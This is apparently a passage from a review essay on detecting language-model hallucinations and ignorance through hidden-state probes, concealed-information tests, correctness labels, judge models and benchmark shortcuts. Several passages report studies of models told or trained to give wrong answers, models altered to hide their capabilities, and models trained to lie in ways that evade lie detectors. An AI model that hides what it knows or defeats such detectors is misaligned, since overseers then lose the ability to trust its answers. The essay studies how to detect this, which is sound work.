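Several studies have found differences in the hidden states. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) reports that models in Meta's LLaMA family process genuine and fabricated answers differently. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) borrows the novel's title but uses probes instead of provocative questions. The probes reached 95% of their best performance by the fourth layer, and were better than an expert human annotator at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination. The models in that study were writing from a text supplied to them, so the result shows that probes can detect departures from a source,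 but not that they can detect missing knowledge.

### Questions that bring the trace out

The results of a human polygraph test depend heavily on the questions. The polygraph records signs of arousal, such as heart rate and sweating, and in the usual form of the test, the examiner treats a strong reaction to an accusing question as a sign of lying. But Chris Frith, a neuroscientist interviewed by Nautilus, notes that all sorts of normal people become anxious when an intimidating police officer questions them, while a psychopathic criminal doesn't react.

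Unfamiliarity is a similarly poor indicator of ignorance. A model can recognise a person's name without knowing the fact it is asked for, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy, or correctly infer a fact about someone it has never come across.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least among people not trained to beat them. The median accuracy in laboratory studies was 0.86, on the same scale as an AUROC. The council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where the examiner has no particular incident to ask about.

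The concealed information test, also called the guilty knowledge test, looks for recognition instead of lying. Suppose a burglar stole a silver clock, and nobody else outside the investigation knows what was taken. The examiner shows the suspect the clock along with three other plausible items. An innocent suspect may be very anxious, but has no reason to react more strongly to the clock than to the rest. If the decoys are equally plausible and the reactions are independent, an innocent suspect has a one in four chance of reacting most strongly to the right item on one question, and a one in 1,024 chance of doing so on five questions in a row.

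Frith considers this approach more plausible than general lie detection. He also mentions patients with brain damage who respond emotionally to pictures of people they can't remember, such as a husband or wife. These patients show physical signs of recognition that they can't report, much as some models contain readable traces of answers they fail to produce.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to hidden states. The method has three steps:

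1. Give the model multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, and record the hidden state at the last token of every option.
2. For each question, subtract the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right one. The average of these differences over all the questions is the recognition direction, *w*.
3. On a new question, score each option by how far its hidden state *x* lies along that direction, *r* = *x* · *w*. The option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises".

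Here are invented scores for two questions:

| Option | Fact the model has learned | Fact it hasn't learned |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Decoy 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Decoy 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Decoy 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

One option scores well above the others in the first column, but none does in the second. If the model chose Decoy 1 on the first question, the gap between the highest score and the score of its answer would be 1.8. If it chose Decoy 3 on the second, the gap would be 0.1. A large gap suggests that the model recognises an answer other than the one it gave. A small gap on a wrong answer, with no high scores, suggests that it doesn't recognise any of the options.

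Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer questions wrongly. The method picked out the right answer 70–87% of the time on questions the models knew and 28–40% of the time on questions they didn't, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Ten known questions were enough to find a good direction in Gemma 2 9B.

The result depends on which token and layer the tester reads, and on how the hidden states are scaled. In Gemma 2 9B, the method found the right answer 85% of the time when it read the last token of an option and 53% when it read the first. The signal was strong in the middle layers and faded towards the final ones. In Gemma 3, the success rate was 39% before Dingeto rescaled the hidden states and about 74% afterwards.

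The method also allows a better test of whether missing knowledge shows up inside a model. A probe that separates known from unknown questions may be relying on differences between the questions themselves. Dingeto ruled this out by keeping the questions the same and changing the model through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge. After unlearning, recognition in Gemma 2 9B fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it had never known.

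The unlearning procedure disrupts the hidden states for the topic, which could make them unreadable for reasons unrelated to ordinary ignorance. A different procedure had a similar effect on a Qwen model (from 85% to 38%) but a weaker one on another model (from 91% to 51%). Dingeto also accepts that light retraining can restore some of what unlearning removes. The experiment is good evidence that the recognition signal depends on something in the model and not only on the question. It is less clear that a model that never learned a fact looks the same as one that has unlearned it.

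The test works only if the right answer is among the options, and a tester who can supply it may not need the test. Dingeto therefore tried a version for open questions that uses the model's own sampled answers as the options. On trivia questions for which an honest model had produced both right and wrong answers, the method chose a right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% for chance and 56% for the model's most consistent answer.

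If a model has never learned a birthday, all its sampled dates will probably be wrong, so the absence of any high-scoring date suggests that it doesn't know the answer. In a model that Dingeto trained to give wrong answers, the highest score separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.78. That is well above chance, but a tester relying on it would misjudge many individual questions.

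Deckard wants questions that provoke a strong reaction, but this is a risky aim when testing a model. When Wang and Lu rewarded an agent for large changes in uncertainty, it ended up asking open-ended questions about creativity. The decoys in a concealed information test guard against this kind of mistake, because the tester compares options within one question.

### What the trace adds to the visible output

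A trace of ignorance in a model's hidden states would have little practical use if the model's output already gave the same information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li and colleagues built a strong detector that did not use hidden states, then measured how much adding them helped.

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model read the name and description of a hacking technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier in a public catalogue. An answer counted as an error only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique or weakness didn't count. The second task was a set of multiple-choice questions. Each model produced more than 8,600 usable answers on the first task and about 1,750 on the second.

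The baseline detector combined five blocks of information:

| Block | Identifier task | Multiple-choice task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The identifiers given | The letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, format, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The whole response | The chosen option |
| Generation | Token scores, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Scores for the four letters, agreement among samples |
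| Prompt | The prompt and type of task | The question and all its options |

A classifier scored each block, and another combined the five scores. The enlarged detector also received a score from the hidden state about 70% of the way up the model's layers. The table below gives the results as AUROCs. Those for the multiple-choice task are from after Li and colleagues added the model's full response to the text block.

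| Task and model | Five blocks | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The headline gains of about 0.004 and 0.039 are both for Llama. Hidden states alone did much better on identifiers than on multiple choice, but they added less to the baseline on identifiers because it was already close to a perfect score. For Qwen, the identifiers in the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and the full baseline reached 0.989, which left room for a gain of at most 0.011.

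The two tasks look more alike when gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement. Hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap on identifiers, for both models, and 16–17% on multiple choice. The identifier task leaves too little room for improvement to show much of what hidden states contain, so a gain of 0.004 there doesn't mean they contain almost nothing new.

The baseline is high partly because the same identifiers could appear in the detector's training and test data, so the detector could learn which ones exist. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well the detector would do on identifiers it hasn't seen. A detector for birthdays would rarely have this advantage, since a date can be right for one person and wrong for another.

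The gain depends on how thorough the baseline is. When the text block contained only the chosen option, Llama's gain on multiple choice was 0.060. Adding the explanations Llama tends to give improved the baseline and cut the gain to 0.039. Qwen usually gives just a letter, so its gain hardly changed. Studies that compare a probe with a weak baseline are therefore likely to overstate what hidden states add.

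Better ways of reading the hidden states only slightly increased the gain over the baseline. On the identifier task, Li and colleagues rewrote each of Qwen's identifiers as a separate statement that the identifier exists, and took the hidden states from those statements. This raised the AUROC for hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but it raised the gain over the baseline only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

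Measuring internal activity seems to help more when a model is hiding an answer. Dingeto tested two models that other researchers had altered to conceal what they could do. Adding the recognition signal to output-based signals made it easier to distinguish hidden answers from unknown ones, raising the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93 for one model and from 0.86 to 0.90 for the other.

Language models can give false answers even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists. The model could supply both of the facts relevant to each question separately, but could still answer wrongly. Three detectors based on internal activity had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.73, and three based on uncertainty in the output had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.59. A detector that could compare the answers with the scientists' full profiles reached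 0.93. Since the model has the facts, a test for ignorance shouldn't flag these errors, so the low scores don't count against the physiological idea. But even a perfect test for ignorance would miss some hallucinations.

### Whether the model can alter the trace

Deckard trusts a blush because the subject can't suppress it. But training can change a model's hidden states as well as its answers, because both come from the same parameters. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that detectors based on internal activity or token probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

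Developers don't normally train a model to hide its ignorance of facts such as birthdays, so for ordinary factual questions an accidental change to the signal is more likely than a deliberate one. Huang and colleagues found that training a model to be more helpful can also make its errors more confident. A probe fitted to one version of a model may also not suit the next. Researchers can also change the signal directly, as they did with Gemma's feature for unfamiliar names. The signal is at best involuntary from one answer to the next, and it isn't fixed in the way the novel supposes a blush to be.

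### Guessing or lying

Testing for hallucinations with a lie detector can suggest that they are lies. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes close to calling them lies. It compares a hallucinating model to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin and makes up an essay about it, complete with a fake source. It states that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates, and that the model therefore "fails an AI lie detector test".

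The post was originally titled "Lies, Not Hallucinations". Its author still likes that description, but friends argued against it, and he or she now calls hallucinations guesses, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide. The model gives its best guess "while knowing that the chance it's right is very small".

A model might hide a better answer, or it might have no better answer and hide its doubt. These two possible deceptions need different tests, and the concealed information test addresses the first. If a model were hiding the right date, that date should score well above the decoys. Dingeto found little sign of this on facts that models don't know. Liu and colleagues compared models with probes and also found little that looked like concealment, except on one set of questions.

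Deception-like activity is more relevant to hidden doubt, but it is hard to interpret. A feature that is active when a model lies might represent an intention to mislead, or just that the model is making something up, as it also does when it writes a short story. To find out, researchers could compare the feature's activity when the model presents a guess as fact with its activity when the model openly calls the same guess a guess. If the activity is equally strong in both cases, the feature indicates guessing rather than deceit.

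The post's explanation of why models guess, that training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, is also too simple. Pretraining penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a less confident one. The explanation fits benchmark grading better.

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that there is nothing to detect, because nothing in the process checks whether the text is true and there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. The first point is correct for a model that answers from its parameters alone. The second is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which changing a model's signal for familiar names led it to invent an answer. A tester could use that signal even if it doesn't amount to understanding, or to knowing that an answer is false.

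## What counts as proof that the model did not know

To show that a signal tracks ignorance, researchers need one set of questions whose answers the model has definitely learned and another whose answers it definitely hasn't. They seldom have either. They usually have answers marked right or wrong, and they assume the model didn't know the ones it got wrong.

### Two cells that the labels get wrong

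This table sorts 1,000 answers by whether the model has learned the fact and whether it answered correctly. The numbers are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model has learned the fact | Ordinary recall: 600 | Recall failure: 100 |
| Model hasn't learned the fact | Lucky guess: 50 | Missing-knowledge error: 250 |

A test for ignorance should flag the 300 answers in the bottom row. If it is scored against correctness labels, it gets credit for flagging the 350 wrong answers instead. Those include the 100 recall failures, where the model has the fact but doesn't produce it, and exclude the 50 lucky guesses, where the model lacks the fact.

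A perfect detector of ignorance would therefore look flawed. It would flag 250 of the 350 wrong answers and 50 of the 650 right ones, giving it a hit rate of 71%, a false alarm rate of 8% and an AUROC of 0.82. More careful grading wouldn't improve these scores, because every answer in the example is already graded correctly.

Nobody knows how many cases belong in each cell. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts in their test, and conclude that many errors blamed on missing knowledge are recall failures. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which has the same title as Ruscio and Thompson's paper. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the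 model. Starting them with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

Supplying the first token also reveals part of the answer. When the right token had ranked second to fifth among the model's choices, supplying it fixed about two thirds of the errors. When the token had ranked below the top thousand, supplying it fixed fewer than a third, and those corrections were probably due in large part to the hint. Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and don't take a correction alone as proof of knowledge.

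Lucky guesses are harder to classify. *Inside-Out* found that for some questions, the right answer appeared among 1,000 samples but the model's own scores didn't distinguish it from the wrong answers, and it notes that the model may have been guessing.

Even a model's "I don't know" is weak evidence that it did not know the answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) recovered the correct answer from the probabilities behind "unsure" replies in a significant fraction of cases.

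### Matching words to an answer key

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to compare its words with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. If *P* is that sequence's share of the answer and *R* its share of the reference, the score is

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Many studies call an answer a hallucination if *F* falls below a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Here are two invented cases:

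| Reference | Model's answer | *F* | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | hallucination |
| 3 July | 15 July | 0.50 | correct |

Both labels are wrong. Word matching penalizes a right answer in a full sentence and forgives a wrong date in the right month.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had three people check 200 answers, selected to include many on which ROUGE-L and a model judge disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations, 40% were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Both figures are lower than they would be on ordinary answers because of how the sample was selected.

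The study then scored the same detectors with both kinds of label. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions, for two models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
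| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, and the last two detectors use hidden states. A detector based on hidden states scores highest for both models with ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy scores highest for both with the judge. The largest change was in perplexity's score with Mistral on real search queries, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but the drop is 31% of the original score.

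Word matching is more accurate when answers are short. Simhi and colleagues cut answers off at five tokens and required an exact match. They read 40 of the answers that did not match, and only one was essentially right.

### Why some label errors matter more than others

Random mistakes in the labels make every detector look worse. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the effect of flipping each label with probability *p*:

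measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

If 15% of the right/wrong labels are flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.71. This calculation assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common, and the loss is greater when one kind is rare. In both cases, the ranking of the detectors stays the same.

The ranking of detectors can change if the labels and a detector err for the same reason. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any such shared bias distorts the AUROC. Their main example is length. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L also penalizes long answers, so the detector gets credit for flagging correct answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong only because they were long.

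One study tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labeling answers, on four models and four sets of questions. Detectors that used only the answer's length were competitive under most labels based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under labels from model judges.

Researchers can, deliberately or not, make a method look better by choosing which correctness labels to use. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how often each method ranked in the top three, first with labels averaged over several judges and then with the labels most favorable to that method. Perplexity's share rose from 12.5% to 44%, semantic entropy's from 12.5% to 33%, and that of answer length alone from 31% to 56%.

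Label errors don't always do so much damage. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several ways of corrupting 15% of the labels on answers based on supplied passages. Random flips made detectors look worse than they were. Mistakes like those human annotators make fell mostly on borderline answers, where the paper suggests the detectors' own errors may have roughly cancelled out.

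### A second model as judge

A judge model can label "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris" as the same answer, but its labels depend on the criteria in its prompt.

Suppose the reference answer for Oasis's first gig is "the Boardwalk" and a model answers "the Boardwalk, in Manchester". The answer is true, but Manchester isn't in the reference. A judge told to check whether the reference supports everything in the answer will call it a hallucination, while a judge told to look for false claims will accept it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two instructions on 900 answers that a person had labeled, using seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about false claims brought the labels closer to the person's and reduced the judge's bias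 toward wrongly calling answers hallucinations. More capable judges weren't always less biased.

A judge model can have a high agreement rate and still err mostly in one direction. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It accepted four of the 873 wrong answers and rejected 83 of the 980 right ones. The agreement rate overstates the judge's accuracy, because the study had already discarded answers that the judge first called hallucinated and then accepted on a second look.

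The right answers that the judge rejected were typically hedged or incomplete. A detector that looks for hedging would flag the same answers and be scored as correct, even though the answers were right. This shared reaction to cautious wording is much harder to notice than an effect of length, which is easy to measure and correct for. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector.

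Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend scoring each detector against several judges with different prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's score could reach 0.04, which is larger than many reported differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, though averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

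### Human experts

Researchers usually check automatic judges against human labels, but human annotators disagree too. Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.81 on 300 shared answers in Valjakka and colleagues' study, and annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* had a kappa of 0.80. A difference of a few points between two automatic judges may therefore be smaller than the uncertainty in the human labels.

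Answers to specialist questions can also be hard to mark right or wrong if no expert helped write the questions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, wrote 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnoses. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions, such as whether Arizona voters need ID, and anyone can verify the answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves and brought in a physician only for the answers. One asks whether someone with joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers has psoriatic arthritis. No doctor could settle that from a sentence, so a label of right or wrong means little. Norman and colleagues conclude that experts have to take part from the start. Their case study is small, but the problem is hard to fix once the questions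 are written.

An expert also judges only the answer. A physician can tell that a diagnosis is false but may not be able to tell whether the model had learned the correct one.

### Facts that the model cannot have learned

Some researchers instead choose questions where they can be certain beforehand that the model doesn't know the answer. Questions about invented names work well for this, but they provide only examples of what the model doesn't know. Examples of what it does know have to involve real things, so a detector may succeed just by distinguishing invented names from real ones.

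Questions about events after a model's training cutoff concern real things, such as the new songs Ferrando and colleagues used to test their features. But the model may still know the answers. The 2026 Winter Olympics took place after many models' cutoffs, but the organisers named Milan and Cortina d'Ampezzo as hosts in 2019. Many facts also stay the same, so an old answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may still be right. A detector can pass the test by reacting to a recent date in the question. The questions also need replacing when developers train the next model on newer text.

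The most reliable labels of what a model doesn't know come from models that researchers train themselves. With ordinary models, a researcher can't be sure that a fact is new, because most facts in real datasets may have been in the training text, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out. Several groups therefore invent people, write biographies of them, and train a model on only some of the biographies.

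Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used such biographies to define the score of a model that knows nothing about the individual people. If all 365 birthdays are equally common, a model that knows only this has an average penalty of ln 365, or 5.90 nats, when it predicts a birthday. A lower average shows that the model has learned something about particular people. They tested the model on sentences worded differently from those it had read about each person, so memorised sentences couldn't explain the result. The average covers the whole population, so it doesn't show which birthdays the model has learned.

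In one study, the main model, which had 44 million parameters, became overconfident about people it had never encountered as soon as it began to learn facts about other people. Confident guessing therefore doesn't require errors in the training text or a grading system that rewards guesses.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) generated 20,000 synthetic people, included 10,000 of them in pretraining, and linked surnames to facts such as birthplace. With probability ρ, a person's birthplace was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise it was random. At ρ = 0.9, a model that has learned the link can correctly name the birthplace of someone who was not in pretraining at least 90% of the time. Nearly all of these unseen people belong in the lucky-guess cell, although the model's guesses are based on good evidence rather than luck.

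Several detectors, including a linear probe and measures based on token probabilities, worked at ρ = 0 but got much worse as ρ rose. The same happened with SmolLM2, a real model with 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on the invented people. The surname link also makes a simple no-knowledge baseline unreliable, because a model can beat it on birthplaces without having read anything about the person.

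Controlled training makes only the "unknown" labels certain. A model can't have learned a fact about an invented person who was absent from its training text, but it may have failed to learn a fact that was in the text. The models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and the biographies they are trained on are much more uniform than ordinary text.

### Fourteen methods re-examined

Kim and colleagues instead kept ordinary questions but replaced the single label "wrong" with the three labels from their re-elicitation test: recall failures, missing-knowledge errors and expressed doubt. They then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and the methods' original authors ran the experiments. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

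Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table gives the average share of each kind of error that these seven missed, before and after Kim and colleagues, when labeling the errors, added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know."

| Kind of error | Missed, doubt not invited | Missed, doubt invited |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-knowledge error | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Recall failure | 35.6% | 35.9% |
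| Expressed doubt | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at flagging answers in which models would admit doubt if invited to. They also gave these answers the highest suspicion scores, 0.61 without the invitation and 0.57 with it. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, since an admission of doubt isn't a hallucination. For a test of ignorance, flagging these answers is correct but not very useful, because a user can often get the same information by inviting the model to admit doubt.

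Missing-knowledge errors were clearly the hardest to detect only when the labels allowed for doubt. Under those labels, they made up just 4% of the errors and were cases where a model asserted an answer even when given the option not to. A single overall miss rate would not show this change, because weighting each miss rate by how common that kind of error was gives about 35% in both columns.

Signals from the answer's wording worked best on expressed doubt and worst on missing-knowledge errors. This is expected, because wording can't reveal doubt that the model never expresses. Of the uncertainty signals, those from internal activity were best at detecting missing-knowledge errors, and they caught more of these than of recall failures. Comparing several answers helped most with correcting recall failures.

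These findings need more testing before anyone designs a detector around them. The study used only two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and only short factual questions. It tested two to four methods for each kind of signal, and some methods belong to more than one group. Miss rates varied between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Given that variation, the gap between 34.2% and 35.6% is not meaningful, and the 50.4% figure could change considerably with a different set of seven methods.

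The gap was wider for correction. Uncertainty-based methods that try to fix errors corrected about 30% of recall failures but only 2–4% of missing-knowledge errors. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of missing-knowledge errors.

Most researchers don't separate these errors. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 40% counted any factual error. The rest used the term for text that departs from a source or contradicts itself. In 11% of the papers, the researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge without checking whether rephrasing the question would fix the error.

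They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the three labels. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations. The sample is small, but it suggests that many researchers already accept the distinction and find it hard to put into practice.

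The way a test labels refusals can change a detector's score. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, *CHORD* (2026) counts them as acceptable, and *OpenHalDet* leaves them out. A detector that flags every "I don't know" would score higher under the first rule, lower under the second and the same under the third, even though it would be equally able to find a confident falsehood in each case.

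### When a test is checked against itself

Repeated questioning gives better labels than a single answer, but it can inflate the scores of detectors that also depend on repetition. Suppose a researcher calls a fact known if a model gives the right answer six times out of six, and unknown if it never does. The answers to each known question then all agree, so their semantic entropy is zero. If the answers to 80% of the unknown questions vary at all, semantic entropy computed from the same samples will have an AUROC of at least 0.90, largely because of how the researcher chose the questions.

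Drawing new samples for the detector removes the effects of chance in the first set, but a question that produced stable answers once tends to do so again. Dropping the questions with one to five right answers, as Simhi and colleagues did, also makes the detector's task easier, because agreement is least informative on those questions.

Checking an agreement test against these labels is only partly circular, because the labels also depend on whether the answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong birthday six times, this rule labels the birthday unknown, but an agreement test would treat it as known, so the test can still fail.

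Kim and colleagues have a related problem with their labels. They define recall failures by inconsistent answers, and acknowledge that methods based on consistency should therefore be expected to suit this category. They answer the charge of circularity by arguing that the methods were never given the paraphrases, and that methods that don't use paraphrasing show the same gap in correction.

That answers the concern that the labels leaked into the tests, but the labels and some of the detectors may still measure the same instability in two ways. The detection results are some evidence against this. If the definition of the labels alone explained the results, uncertainty-based detectors should have caught recall failures much more often than missing-knowledge errors. They caught the two about equally often when the model wasn't invited to express doubt. The argument is weaker for correction,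 because the label "missing knowledge" already means that dozens of attempts to get the right answer by changing the prompt or the sampling had failed.

Independent evidence that a model did not know a fact has to come from something other than its repeated answers. Simhi and colleagues' steering experiment changed the model's internal activity and corrected more errors when the model had seemed to know the fact. But steering may work because the right answer was already nearly the most probable one, which would also explain why the model had produced it before. Dingeto's unlearning experiment changes the model while keeping the questions fixed, but it may damage more than the targeted facts. Wang and colleagues left some people out of the training text, so the label "unknown" for those people doesn't depend on the model's answers or hidden states.

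## Shortcuts, transfer and base rates

Even with reliable labels, a detector can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's ignorance. Suppose a model answers 80% of geography questions correctly but only 20% of history questions. A detector that flags every history question, without looking at the model or its answers, has an AUROC of 0.80 on an equal mix of the two. Within either subject its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't identify which history questions the model can answer or which geography questions it can't.

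### Answers written to be wrong

Other shortcuts come from the way a dataset gets its false answers. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), most hallucination benchmarks use wrong answers that a language model wrote on purpose. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to write plausible but false answers, such as U.S. Highway 70 where the right answer was Highway 60. ChatGPT wrote two for each question and chose the more plausible one. A detector trained on these pairs may learn how ChatGPT writes a falsehood instead of how a model behaves when a question is beyond its knowledge.

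*PARALLAX* tested how much of the reported success in this field comes from such clues. The researchers ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and four of the methods on two of the datasets with 11 other models. As a control, they added a baseline that only compares the wording of the false and reference answers and uses nothing from inside the model. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

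| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variance of hidden states over ten answers | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT, the study's own probe, reads how the hidden states change between four upper layers. SAPLMA here is a simple probe on one layer.

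The study argues that a method that scores about as high as the wording baseline is only picking up phrasing. Similar scores alone don't show this, because two detectors can reach the same AUROC in different ways. The baseline also uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use wouldn't have. Better evidence comes from a second run, in which DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on answers the model had generated itself to HaluEval's questions.

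The prompt format matters too. *PARALLAX* describes HaluEval as putting the right and the false answer in the same prompt, but in Li and colleagues' original test, each prompt contains only one of them. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval for probes modelled on SAPLMA, while SAPLMA itself scored 0.54 in *PARALLAX*. The difference in format could explain much of this gap. Either way, a near-perfect score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a detector works on a model's own mistakes.

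The scores of 0.91 on HaluBench look more encouraging, but only 900 of its roughly 15,000 examples, those from RAGTruth, are ordinary model output. *PARALLAX* treats the dataset as a collection of freely generated answers. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who introduced HaluBench in *Lynx*, drew on six sources. About 10,000 examples come from HaluEval itself. Four other sources contained only right answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o make small changes to some of these until they contradicted the accompanying passage.

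The HaluBench scores therefore mostly measure how well probes spot planted errors. DRIFT and SAPLMA still beat the wording baseline by about 0.14, so the phrasing that the baseline measures doesn't fully explain their scores.

### Answers about a supplied passage

HaluBench and RAGTruth also test whether a model can judge if an answer is faithful to a given passage, which is a different skill from recalling facts. Ravi and colleagues state that factual accuracy is out of scope. If the passage gives the wrong birthday, an answer that repeats it counts as faithful, while one that gives the right birthday from memory counts as a hallucination.

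According to the text of *PARALLAX*, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none was significantly better than chance. But the study's table lists 0.78 for the variance of hidden states and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. Other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's AUROC on a medical dataset, which is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another, so the general pattern is safer to rely on than any single number.

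Another reason not to read too much into the low RAGTruth scores is that the researchers apparently recorded Llama 3.3's hidden states while it processed other models' answers. The human labels in RAGTruth are for answers that various models wrote before Llama 3.3 existed. One model's hidden states may reveal little about gaps in another model's knowledge.

TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, is closer to a test of knowledge. SAPLMA scored as high as 0.75 on it, the best result that *PARALLAX* didn't attribute to wording, and averaged 0.71 over the 12 models. The variance method scored 0.27, far worse than guessing, because the model's hidden states vary little when it repeats a popular myth. Reversing the scores would give 0.73. But a detector set up on HaluBench, where high variance is a warning sign, would tend to rate myths as more reliable than correct answers.

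### What the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from question-side information. Their method, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), has four steps:

1. Put a set of questions to a model, such as Llama 3 8B, and mark each answer right or wrong.
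2. Train a classifier to predict the marks from the model's hidden state just before the answer.
3. Train the same kind of classifier to predict the same marks from the output of sBERT, a separate program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. With 22.7 million parameters, it can represent a question's topic and format but stores few facts.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The score from step 3 is the AQE, since sBERT has no access to Llama. The remainder is an estimate of what Llama's own state adds:

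model's contribution ≈ AUROC from hidden states − AUROC from the question alone

Seo and colleagues describe three main shortcuts that a classifier can learn from questions:

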